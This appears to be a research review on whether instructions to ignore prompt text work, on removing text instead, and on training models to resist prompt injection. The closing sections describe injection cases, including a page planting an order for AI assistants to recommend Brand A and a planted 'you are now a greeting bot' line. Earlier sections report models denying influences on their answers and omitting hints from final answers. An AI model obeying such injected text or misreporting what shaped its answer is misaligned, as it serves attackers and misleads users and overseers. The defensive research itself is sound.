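These experiments used small models. Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two with 20 billion parameters. Some, including GPT-2, had no training in following instructions, so a prohibition was only more text for them to continue. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or no rebound. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated their internal measurements on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with prompts that described the forbidden idea without naming it, and found the same order. Neither team tested a leading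 commercial model. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, but anyone could compare how often a commercial model names an idea after a prohibition and after a neutral mention.

Ironic process theory also gives little reason to expect rebound in a model. Under the theory, mental load uses up the effort people need to search for distractions. Extra text gives a model more to attend to, which may weaken the influence of both the instruction and the forbidden word, but it doesn't use up effort in that way.

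On present evidence, the claim that suppressing an idea strengthens it doesn't carry over to models, and it is shaky even for people. For models as for people, though, an instruction to avoid something has to identify it. If the idea would not otherwise have come up, naming it puts it into the context. If the content is already there, as with the withdrawn $48,000 quotation, repeating it probably matters less, but a user can still write "ignore the supplier's first quotation" and leave out the figure.

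## Telling a language model to ignore text that stays in its prompt

A user who learns that a figure in a file is wrong can leave it there and tell the model not to use it. In the supplier example, the email quoting $48,000 stays in the context, and the user adds "ignore the supplier's first quotation". This takes a few seconds, whereas deleting the quotation means finding every copy of it. Leaving it in the context also keeps it available for other questions, such as how much the price has changed.

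Researchers have told language models to ignore outdated values, numerical hints and misleading descriptions that stay in the prompt. They have also tested a related case, in which a speaker takes back something they implied.

### Values that later values replace

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories. The stream might set "visual art" to Braque, then set "tools" to hook remover, then change "visual art" to Pollock. At the end, the model had to report the latest value in each category. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400.

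Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Medium-sized and large models began with perfect accuracy, but at 400 values per category, all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to 0%. Most errors were earlier values from the same category, although at the highest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Text length doesn't explain the decline, because in streams of equal length, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when tracking two categories and less than 5% accurate when tracking all 46.

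The researchers inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, after most of the old values. With 100 values per category, the instructions raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and they made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. When the models made mistakes in the categories an instruction covered, they tended to answer with a value from just before it, which they did not do in the other categories. The instruction may have drawn attention to the outdated values next to it, much as a lawyer's objection can draw jurors' attention to testimony.

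Wang and Sun did not test streams with only one value per category, which would give the never-exposed baseline. That baseline would probably be close to 100% for the larger models, since they made no mistakes with three values per category. If old values lowered such a model's accuracy by 60 points, an instruction that restored fewer than 10 of those points would leave a residual influence (R) above 0.83.

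Asking models to work out where the answer was did not help either. They correctly replied that it was at the end of the stream, but did no better at retrieving it.

The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, the assistant replies with invented ones, and the user announces a new set of updates. This exchange makes the earlier updates look like part of a finished task, without any instruction to ignore them. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as accurate at 150 values per category as it normally was at 30 to 45.

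Even this was far from complete disregarding. Only 120 updates followed the fake exchange, or about 2.6 per category, so a model that disregarded everything earlier should have done as well as it normally would with 2.6. If accuracy falls with the logarithm of the number of values, then

$$R \approx \frac{\ln 30 - \ln 2.6}{\ln 150 - \ln 2.6} \approx 0.60$$

Using 45 instead of 30 gives about 0.70. An ordinary sentence stating that a new session had begun had little effect, so the format of a conversation turn seems to matter more than the words. The trick is also too indiscriminate for most uses, because it weakens the influence of all the text before it, including facts that are still valid.

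Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to test how well 39 models recalled the first and latest values in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on first values, and the difference was large (d = 1.73). People usually show the reverse pattern, in which new information disrupts memory of the old. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), in which models play jurors, similarly reports "sticky early impressions". This tendency to favor early information works against corrections, which come after the text they correct.

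The comparison can't provide an R because it did not include an instruction to ignore the old values. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the problem to how attention works rather than to a lack of capacity, because larger models were hardly better at reporting the latest value. But one of their results suggests that the problem is not inevitable. On a scale of up to about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 for latest values and 178 for first values, whereas OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 186. How developers build or train models must make a large difference.

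These tests are also much harder than most real files. With three values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% on the latest value. An email thread with one withdrawn quotation is closer to that test than to one with 300 updates.

### Numbers offered as hints

A numerical hint can be harder to ignore than an outdated value that appears alongside the current one, because the text may contain no correct answer to use instead. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions from a forecasting game, such as what the temperature would be in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 pm. The prompt gave the temperature at that time the previous Sunday, 68°F, and a prediction from someone connected with the game, which was 60°F in one version and 76°F in the other.

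On 12 questions of this kind, the researchers also told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the hint came from an expert and that they should ignore it. They ran each version 30 times. Their published averages are enough to calculate R, because a model that never saw a prediction would read the same prompt in both versions. The baseline for the gap between its two average answers is therefore zero, and

$$R = \frac{\text{gap when told to ignore the prediction}}{\text{gap with no instruction}}$$

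| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the gap grew | 5 | 9 |
| Questions on which it shrank | 6 | 3 |
| Questions on which it stayed the same | 1 | 0 |
| Median R | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The instruction had almost no effect on the typical question. GPT-4o's two forecasts for Ottawa differed by 15.3 degrees without the instruction and by 15.6 with it. The predictions themselves were only 16 degrees apart.

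These models are now old, and the wording may have undermined the instruction, because calling the source an expert gives the model a reason to trust the number it is supposed to ignore. The prediction is therefore more like the illegal recording in Kassin and Sommers's murder trial than the inaudible one. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had called the prediction a random guess.

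A later study, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), tested remedies for anchoring, but none of them told the model to ignore the number. The closest was a request to think carefully and cautiously, which slightly raised the share of questions on which an anchor had a clear effect, from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the model to set out a standard for its answer before answering lowered the share to 24.7% for Llama but had no effect for Qwen.

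Irrelevant numbers had less effect on larger models. In one example, the researchers mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. Such numbers clearly affected answers to 67.5% of questions for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 but only 5% for Qwen3-235B. An instruction to ignore an irrelevant number may be unnecessary for a model like Qwen3-235B.

### Misleading descriptions

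A description can mislead without containing a false figure. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. At each step, the models also had to rate their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Whatever these ratings mean, they should not improve while the task is going just as badly.

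Some runs included a tool whose description said it reset the model's "internal processing state" and recommended it for relieving "strain". The tool did nothing, but the models' ratings fell after they used it. Other runs offered a neutral status check instead, which gives an approximate baseline for models that never saw the reset tool's description. In a third version, Szeider offered the reset tool but told the models that language about strain was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only their progress on the task. The table gives the average change in rating after a model used the tool it was offered.

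| Model | Status check | Reset tool | Reset tool with instruction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −0.57 | −1.38 | −1.12 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.30 | −1.52 | −2.41 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.08 | −0.38 | −0.48 | too uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | −1.48 | never used it | not available |

For Grok, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Gemini's figures look as if the instruction backfired, but a single run supplied 17 of its 45 uses of the tool. Counting every use equally instead gives an average change of −1.71 and an R of about 1.2. For both models, chance could explain the difference between the instructed and uninstructed versions.

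The instruction therefore failed in two of the four models and didn't clearly succeed in the other two. GPT-5.1 used the tool only 16 times after receiving the instruction, too few to measure the instruction's effect. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether. Its average rating over the whole session was 3.53, compared with 3.65 in the runs with the status check and 3.01 in the uninstructed runs with the reset tool. That would give an R of about 0.19, but the model achieved this by avoiding the tool, which an agent can't do with an email it has already read.

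### Implications that a speaker takes back

Sometimes a model should drop content that the text only implies. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This implies that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that the drinks must have been bought by now, she cancels the implication without withdrawing anything she said. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 such cases in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. Nobody tells the model to ignore anything in them, so they resemble retractions more than admonitions.

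The researchers asked models whether the implied statement was true, both with and without the cancellation. A model passed if it rated the statement more likely true than false without the cancellation and gave it a lower probability with the cancellation. On 50 cases from recorded conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, passed 40% of the time, compared with 72% for people. On short invented dialogues, it passed 76% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

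Most of the gap on real conversations comes from models missing the implication. Qwen, like all but one of the main models, recognized fewer than half of these implications. So if it passed 40% of cases, it must have lowered its probability in at least 80% of the cases where it noticed the implication. The corresponding figure for people is about 92%. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models recognize implications than of how well they can drop a conclusion.

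Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. GPT-5.4 kept its view in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but passed in only 32% when the remark cancelled the implication. The comparison is unfair because a model that never noticed the implication gets credit for keeping its view but automatically fails the other test. The team estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten sampled answers per case, which is too few to detect a modest change.

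Replacing the cancellations with outright denials helped, but most scores were still not perfect. The paper reports how often a probability fell rather than how far, so R is not available for any of these results. A drop from 90% to 89% counts as a success, though it would leave almost all of the implication's influence in place.

### Reasons, warnings and alternatives

People sometimes disregard information better when they have a reason to, when someone warns them beforehand, or when they have another explanation to put in its place. None of the model experiments described above isolates the effect of any of these.

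Szeider's instruction gave the models a reason to ignore the misleading language by calling it cosmetic, but no group received the instruction without that reason. The models read the instruction before they used the tool, so it also served as a warning, but no group read it afterwards. Both comparisons would be easy to run, and so would a version of Kassin and Sommers's test.

There is slightly more evidence about alternatives. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On the eight questions where one prediction was above its original answer and the other below, its new answer was almost the same as the original. For Ottawa, it forecast 68.5°F, compared with 68°F when it had seen neither prediction. On the other four questions, its answers stayed well away from the originals, in one case 10 instead of 6. GPT-4 was apparently balancing the two predictions rather than disregarding them,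 so this remedy works only when the errors cancel out.

Giving the model the correct information may be more effective than telling it to ignore the wrong information. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studied models that simulate users with particular profiles. In these simulations, one attribute, such as a style, can influence choices that should depend on another, such as attitude to risk. Telling the models which attributes should count reduced the influence of the others but did not remove it. In a separate test, stating the affected attribute directly left only 5–31% of the unwanted influence on a log-odds scale. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but for an agent drawing up a budget, "the price is now $41,000" is probably safer than "ignore the $48,000".

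Earlier results also suggest that models ignore content more easily when they have another source for the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, anchors had no effect on facts that the model already knew. Shnaidman's Qwen2.5-7B almost completely disregarded a user's insistence when the questions were ones it could often answer correctly on its own. GPT-4o, by contrast, had no such knowledge of next Sunday's weather. If this explanation is right, an instruction to ignore a withdrawn figure will work worst when the file contains no other figure. But the explanation is still a guess, because these experiments used different models and different instructions.

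There is also reason to doubt that telling a model why it should ignore something would help as much as it helps jurors. Kukreja and colleagues found that the attention heads that locate the answer already mostly ignore unrelated text. Accuracy fell partly because other heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text and then contributed less to the correct answer. Blocking about ten of these heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. A written explanation would have to change what those heads do, and the researchers did not try one.

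Most of these findings are also about models that companies have since replaced. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, Szeider's four models were the leading ones of October 2025, and the newest OpenAI model that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4. The leading models of late 2026 may follow such instructions much better. Models already differed widely a year earlier, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on overwritten values show.

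### Why "I ignored it" is weak evidence

A model told to ignore a quotation may reply that it did so. In one experiment, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) instructed models to report any hint they noticed and say whether they would follow or ignore it. Such a statement may not be accurate, and testing it requires comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, made that comparison for 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Nobody told the models to ignore the hints. Depending on the model, they switched to the suggested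 wrong answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases. (Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of these switches may be chance.)

A second model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, leaving more than 3,000 cases where it did not. The rate was especially low, at 35.5%, for hints about what the model had supposedly answered before. A different judging method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

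The final answers that users see are much less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Models also deny influences that experimenters can measure, which is different from not mentioning them. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from a model's reasoning and checked whether its most likely next word changed. When it did, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would make a difference. Across four models and three sets of questions, the models wrongly answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of these words. Larger models were not consistently better. On two of the three sets, the 9-billion-parameter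 Qwen model was wrong more often than the 4-billion-parameter one.

Many of these influences may be trivial. In the paper's main example, deleting the word "and" changes the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant", but the two already had nearly equal probabilities (14.4% and 12.1%). But Jiang and colleagues also found larger effects. When they deleted words from the question and measured the change in the whole response, models still denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that mattered.

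Human annotators agreed that 87% of 150 words whose influence a model had denied were superfluous to the reasoning. When asked whether a word affected its answer, a model seems to judge whether the word *should* have mattered, as a sensible reader would. A withdrawn quotation shouldn't matter, so a model is likely to report that it didn't, even if it did. A more reliable check is to run the model again on a copy of the file that never contained the quotation.

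## Removing text from the prompt instead

If telling jurors to disregard a confession isn't enough, the judge can only declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors. Someone using a language model can remove the text from the prompt and run the same model again. They can then use the answer it gives without having read the text, as well as compare other answers against it.

*Deletion* removes particular passages, while *truncation* drops everything before a certain point. A *summary* can also replace the old text, and *reconstruction* means writing a new prompt that contains only the facts that still hold. In the supplier example, deletion takes out the email quoting $48,000, and truncation drops the whole thread up to the withdrawal. A summary might read "the supplier is revising its price". A reconstruction would list the delivery fee, the budget and the fact that the price is unknown.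 Software usually does this editing, but *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface in which users revise the conversation history themselves.

### Recovering from a user's insistence

Shnaidman's *Reset Is Not Recovery* is the most direct comparison of removing text with instructing the model to disregard it. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, one about common misconceptions and one with harder questions, for a total of 14 pairs of model and question set. For each question, Shnaidman picked a wrong answer in advance. The user first suggested that this might be the answer, then claimed to be pretty sure, and finally insisted that it was definitely correct, with the model replying each time.

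Shnaidman then applied one of several repairs and asked the question again. A pair counted as recovered only if its averages passed five comparisons with the clean conversation. The probability of the wrong answer had to be within 0.025 of its clean value. Accuracy could be at most one percentage point lower, and the probability of the correct answer at most 0.025 lower. The other two comparisons checked that the model was about as certain of its answers as in the clean conversation.

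| Repair | Insistence still in context? | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the insistence | Yes | 2 |
| User admits having been wrong | Yes | 2 |
| System message warns against unsupported claims | Yes | 2 |
| User asks the model to verify its answer first | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral summary | No | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | No | 12 |
| Deletion of the whole conversation | No | 14 |
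| Truncation to the last message | No | 14 |

The figure of 2 applies to each of the first three repairs separately, though not necessarily to the same two pairs. It looks generous for the plain request to ignore the insistence. Only two pairs came within 0.025 of the clean value by the published averages, and one of those was 3.4 percentage points less accurate than in the clean conversation. The other pair that Shnaidman counted was probably Llama-3.1-8B on the misconceptions, which overcorrected, giving the wrong answer a probability 0.058 below the baseline.

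A repair can fail the tests and still help. On the harder questions, asking Qwen2.5-14B to ignore the insistence cut the probability of the wrong answer from 0.957 to 0.356. The clean value was 0.084, so R was about 0.31, which is a large improvement but far from recovery.

Deletion had to get a perfect score because it left the prompt word for word the same as the clean prompt, and Shnaidman read the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling answers. Truncation was a slightly harder test because the prompt still contained a request to ignore any earlier preference, but that request was harmless when there was nothing to ignore.

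The summary and the reconstruction were fixed texts that Shnaidman wrote, and neither singled out the wrong answer. The few pairs that failed with these texts therefore can't have failed because a model followed the user's claim. More likely, the new wording shifted the answers a little, which is enough to fail these strict tests. The results also don't show how well a summary would work if a model wrote it after reading the whole argument.

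Such a summary might well mention the rejected claim, and another of Shnaidman's experiments suggests that even a rejection can make the wrong answer more likely. The user's full insistence made that answer 0.303 more probable than in the clean conversation, averaged over all 14 pairs. When the earlier text contained only a statement that the answer was unsupported or incorrect, it was still 0.072 more probable. A summary should therefore omit the claim if possible, rather than name it and reject it.

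Removing some of the user's insistent messages reduced their effect, but the effect disappeared only when all three were removed. In five pairs where the insistence had left a large effect, the wrong answer's probability was on average 0.462 higher than in the clean conversation. Removing the strongest message lowered this difference to 0.408, and removing the two strongest lowered it to 0.278. About 60% of the effect therefore remained with just the mildest message, in which the user merely thought the wrong answer "might be" correct.

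### What deletion leaves behind

Shnaidman could remove everything the wrong claim had affected by removing one conversation. This is rarely possible with an agent's files. By the time the supplier withdraws its quotation, the agent may have concluded that the purchase is over budget, written this in a message and saved a note for later sessions. A colleague may have copied the price into the minutes of a meeting. Deleting the supplier's email would leave all of these in place.

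A model's own earlier text can cause problems even when the user has said nothing false. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

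When Huang and colleagues gave four models only the user's latest message, however, the quality of the models' replies fell substantially, as judged by GPT-5. Replacing each of a model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full replies.

Saved notes are harder to clean up because they can be several steps removed from the bad source. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studied knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that agents build from documents. After a real retraction, one cleanup method lowered the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%. In another test, the same method had no effect because the damage was in links and summaries derived from the facts rather than in the facts themselves.

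A model can still repeat an error that has been removed from one source if other sources in the prompt contain it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had models write short news articles from a packet of conflicting accounts, together with articles that models had written earlier. One packet concerned a NASA briefing in Washington, although most of the accounts put it in Houston. Liu edited an earlier article, changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". A model that read the edited version still wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

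Across 12 facts and two rounds of writing, the false claim appeared without an explicit rejection in 71 of 96 articles when the earlier articles were intact, and in 72 of 96 when they had been edited. This is unsurprising because each packet still contained six other items with the false version. The edits also changed only 28 of the 60 earlier articles in the whole experiment, so in many cases the models read the same text both times. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well complete removal works, but it does show that removing an error from one document doesn't help when other sources still contain it.

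Liu also compared writers given earlier generated articles with writers given outside material. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the first group and 85 of 96 in the second, but the first group endorsed it less often (14 articles compared with 22). Models had repeated the error cautiously, as something other people reported. Anyone checking a summary for a withdrawn price should therefore look for the price itself, not only for sentences that treat it as correct.

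### Recording what each conclusion rests on

Dependency tracking records the premises of each conclusion when the agent reaches it. If a premise later stops holding, software can use these records to find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the truth maintenance systems that Doyle described in 1979.

Suppose the agent takes three steps after reading the quotation. It adds the $3,000 delivery fee from the contract and gets a total of $51,000. It notes that this exceeds the $50,000 budget. It then notes that the director must approve the purchase, for two separate reasons: it is over budget, and the company requires approval for every new supplier.

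| Record | Rests on | After the supplier withdraws the price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $48,000 | Supplier's email | Withdrawn |
| Delivery fee of $3,000 | Contract | Stands |
| Step 1: total of $51,000 | Price and delivery fee | Unsettled |
| Step 2: over budget | Step 1 and the budget | Unsettled |
| Step 3: director must approve | Step 2, *or* the rule on new suppliers | Stands |

A conclusion stands if at least one of its justifications is intact, and a justification is intact only if all its premises stand:

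$$\text{stands}(c) = \bigvee_{J \,\in\, \text{justifications of } c} \;\; \bigwedge_{p \,\in\, J} \text{stands}(p)$$

Step 2 becomes uncertain rather than false, because the new price might also exceed the budget. If the new price is $41,000, the total is $44,000, which is within budget.

Step 3 shows why deleting everything downstream is too crude. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for independent support before invalidating a conclusion. It excludes circular support, so two conclusions can't remain valid just by supporting each other after their shared premise is removed.

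Looking only one step ahead isn't enough either, since it would find the total but miss the note about the budget. He and colleagues compared the two approaches on 64 cases whose true dependencies they already knew. A one-step search found exactly the right set of conclusions in 13 cases, while following the whole chain did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read just the relevant chain, which suggests that following a chain is easy once somebody has written it down.

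Agents do much worse when the chain is scattered across old sessions. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check. In one case, a library had passed because it used a model that had passed, which in turn relied on a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, a notice revoked the key without mentioning the library. The agent then published the library, relying on a record that had been true when it was written.

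Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that depended on something that had failed. When they decided from memory alone and a record about the failure was in the context, they still published 199 of 318 affected items. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, so this weakness is not limited to old models.

Wang and colleagues then added dependency records and marked a stored pass as unsettled whenever anything it depended on had failed. With this change, agents published only 0.3% of the affected items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Distrusting every pass recorded before the latest failure was just as safe, but took 32% more checks than tracking dependencies.

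The method depends on the records being complete. When users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check that relied on it, the share of affected items that agents published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Agents published 1 of 370 such items when the recorded chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. *PACMI* avoids this problem by having annotators supply the links, but nobody will do that for an ordinary email thread.

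Some consequences also lie outside the agent's memory. If the agent has already told the director that the purchase is over budget, marking its own note as unsettled doesn't unsend the message. *MemTX* (2026) reverses such actions where it can and logs the rest as effects it can no longer undo. It also rebuilds summaries from the sources that remain.

### Removing entries from a model's cache

As a model reads a prompt, it caches the keys and values that attention uses for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The entries for later tokens already reflect everything before them. If software cuts the withdrawn quotation out of the cache, its influence remains in the entries for all the text that followed. Removing that influence exactly requires deleting the quotation from the text and having the model reread everything after it, which can be slow when the prompt is long.

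*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster substitute. It is trained to replace the cached entries for the bad passage with new ones, so that the model continues as if the passage had never been there. The cached entries for the later text stay unchanged, so the new entries have to counteract the passage's influence on them.

In one test, two sentences gave different numbers for the same key, and the model had to report the second number after the first was erased. In another, the model answered questions about long documents, each containing a misleading passage that had to be removed. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

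| Method | Numbers, 1,000 tokens | Numbers, 32,000 tokens | Three sets of document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything after the passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cut the passage's entries from the cache | 0% | 3% | 63–79% |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 5% | 51% | 33–64% |
| Replace the entries (KVEraser) | 100% | 100% | 90–94% |

Rereading scored 100% on the document questions by design, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading passage. The instruction was at a disadvantage in both tests because it repeated the forbidden text in full just before the question. Still, the results clearly show that cutting entries from a cache is not the same as deleting the text.

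The learned method saves a lot of time. In the numbers test with another model, Qwen3-8B, rereading took 17.6 times as long at 32,000 tokens as at 1,000, while KVEraser took only about 30% longer. But KVEraser isn't reliable enough for security. When Li and colleagues used it to erase malicious instructions about which tool to choose, Qwen3-8B still picked the attacker's tool in 14 of 100 cases.

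In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a small network to find entries that later ones have replaced and reduce the attention they receive. With this network, the model reported the latest value 99.5% of the time when an item had five successive values, 97.0% with ten, and only 16.5% with thirty.

The model had only about 800,000 parameters and worked on artificial data. With an ordinary cache, it was right only 8% of the time even when there was just one value, and so no outdated value to interfere. It had barely learned the task with that cache, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from forgetting.

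### When removal is not available

Removing text requires knowing which text is bad. Li and colleagues assume that another system has already found the passage, and most of the other methods also start with information already known to have been withdrawn. These methods can't help with a false figure that nobody has noticed or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

The model may also need the text for another task. An agent negotiating with the supplier needs the old price to judge the new one, and an assistant explaining why a journal retracted an article has to read the article. A developer can sometimes split the work, giving the model the full file for the negotiation and a copy without the old price for the budget. Splitting the work doesn't help when the model needs the text for one purpose but must not rely on it for another in the same answer.

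A duty to keep records is less of an obstacle, because developers can remove text from the prompt and keep it in an archive. The duty rules out removal only when the model has to work from the complete record, such as when auditing an agent's past decisions. An auditor who never sees the $48,000 figure can't tell why the agent reported an overspend. Then the developer can only tell the model to ignore the figure, or train it beforehand on prompts with and without that kind of content.

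## Training models not to obey injected instructions

Nobody can delete a planted instruction that nobody has noticed, so developers train models in advance to leave such instructions alone.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for a durable kettle under $50. On one of the pages the assistant reads, someone has planted an order telling AI assistants to recommend Brand A and a claim that Brand A's kettle lasted twice as long as its rivals in laboratory tests. The order is a prompt injection because it tries to make the assistant follow someone other than the shopper, whereas the claim contains no instruction.

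A well-trained assistant disobeys the order and compares the kettles on their merits. But durability is one of those merits, so an assistant that believes the planted durability claim may still rank Brand A first. To *discount* the planted text as well as disobey it, the assistant would have to give the claim no weight as evidence.

In an invented example, suppose the assistant recommends Brand A in 20% of runs when the page lacks the planted text. With the text, it does so in 90% of runs before training and 45% after. The trained assistant's answers might all look like sensible comparisons of kettles, but residual influence (R) would still be (45 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 0.36.

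An assistant shouldn't discount everything on such a page, because the page may also give the correct price and capacity. If the manufacturer wrote the whole page, the claim about durability may even be true, and the assistant should treat it like any other advertisement.

### A fixed order of authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and then tool results, such as web pages.

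A lower-ranked instruction can be compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should comply. To teach this, the team took requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split them into smaller instructions and spread these across the ranks. The model learned to respond as if it had read the whole request in one place.

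Other instructions conflict with higher-ranked ones, as when a customer tells the assistant to sell a car for $1. For these, the team mostly trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

There were exceptions. When a conflicting instruction left nothing sensible to answer, the model learned to refuse. In another training example, the developer asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is a planted statement that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output". The model can't find those verbs without reading the planted text, so it has to use the text without obeying it.

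For web browsing, the team used a simpler rule that treated every instruction on a page as conflicting. Training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The trained model also rejected more harmless requests on two tests, where the team had designed the requests to resemble attacks.

Later work keeps the ranking of instructions but changes the training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions and generated new attacks during training. This raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalizes more severe violations more heavily.

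### Keeping instructions and data apart

A ranking helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them. The program also deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an attacker can't use them to make text on a web page look like the user's instruction.

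The team then trained two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary examples of instructions and good answers. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added an unrelated instruction to that data. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction.

Attack success is the share of tests in which a model follows the injected instruction. For handwritten attacks, it fell from as much as 96% before training to at most 2% after. Training hardly affected usefulness, measured as the share of a model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model. This share went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

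This protection depends on the software labelling text correctly. If a shopper copies a web page into their own message, the software gives any instruction planted in the page the shopper's authority.

### Training on a wanted and a rejected answer

StruQ shows the model only the answer it should give. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this isn't enough, because a model can produce a vast number of answers, and making one more likely has little effect on most of the others. Their method also shows the model an answer to avoid.

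*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), an improved version of the method, gives an example. The user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data consists of the word "Omelette" and the question "What are the origins of yoga?" The desired answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is a history of yoga.

The model writes both answers itself before training starts. It writes the recipe from a prompt without the yoga question, so the wanted answer is again the never-exposed baseline. It writes the history of yoga from a prompt containing only that question.

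Training then minimizes this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, including the yoga question.
- $y_w$ is the wanted answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
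- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- $\beta$ sets how much a change in these probabilities counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The ratio $r(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the recipe and divides the probability of the yoga answer by 1,000. The input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91) = 0.76, and the loss falls to about 0.38, mostly because the yoga answer has become less likely.

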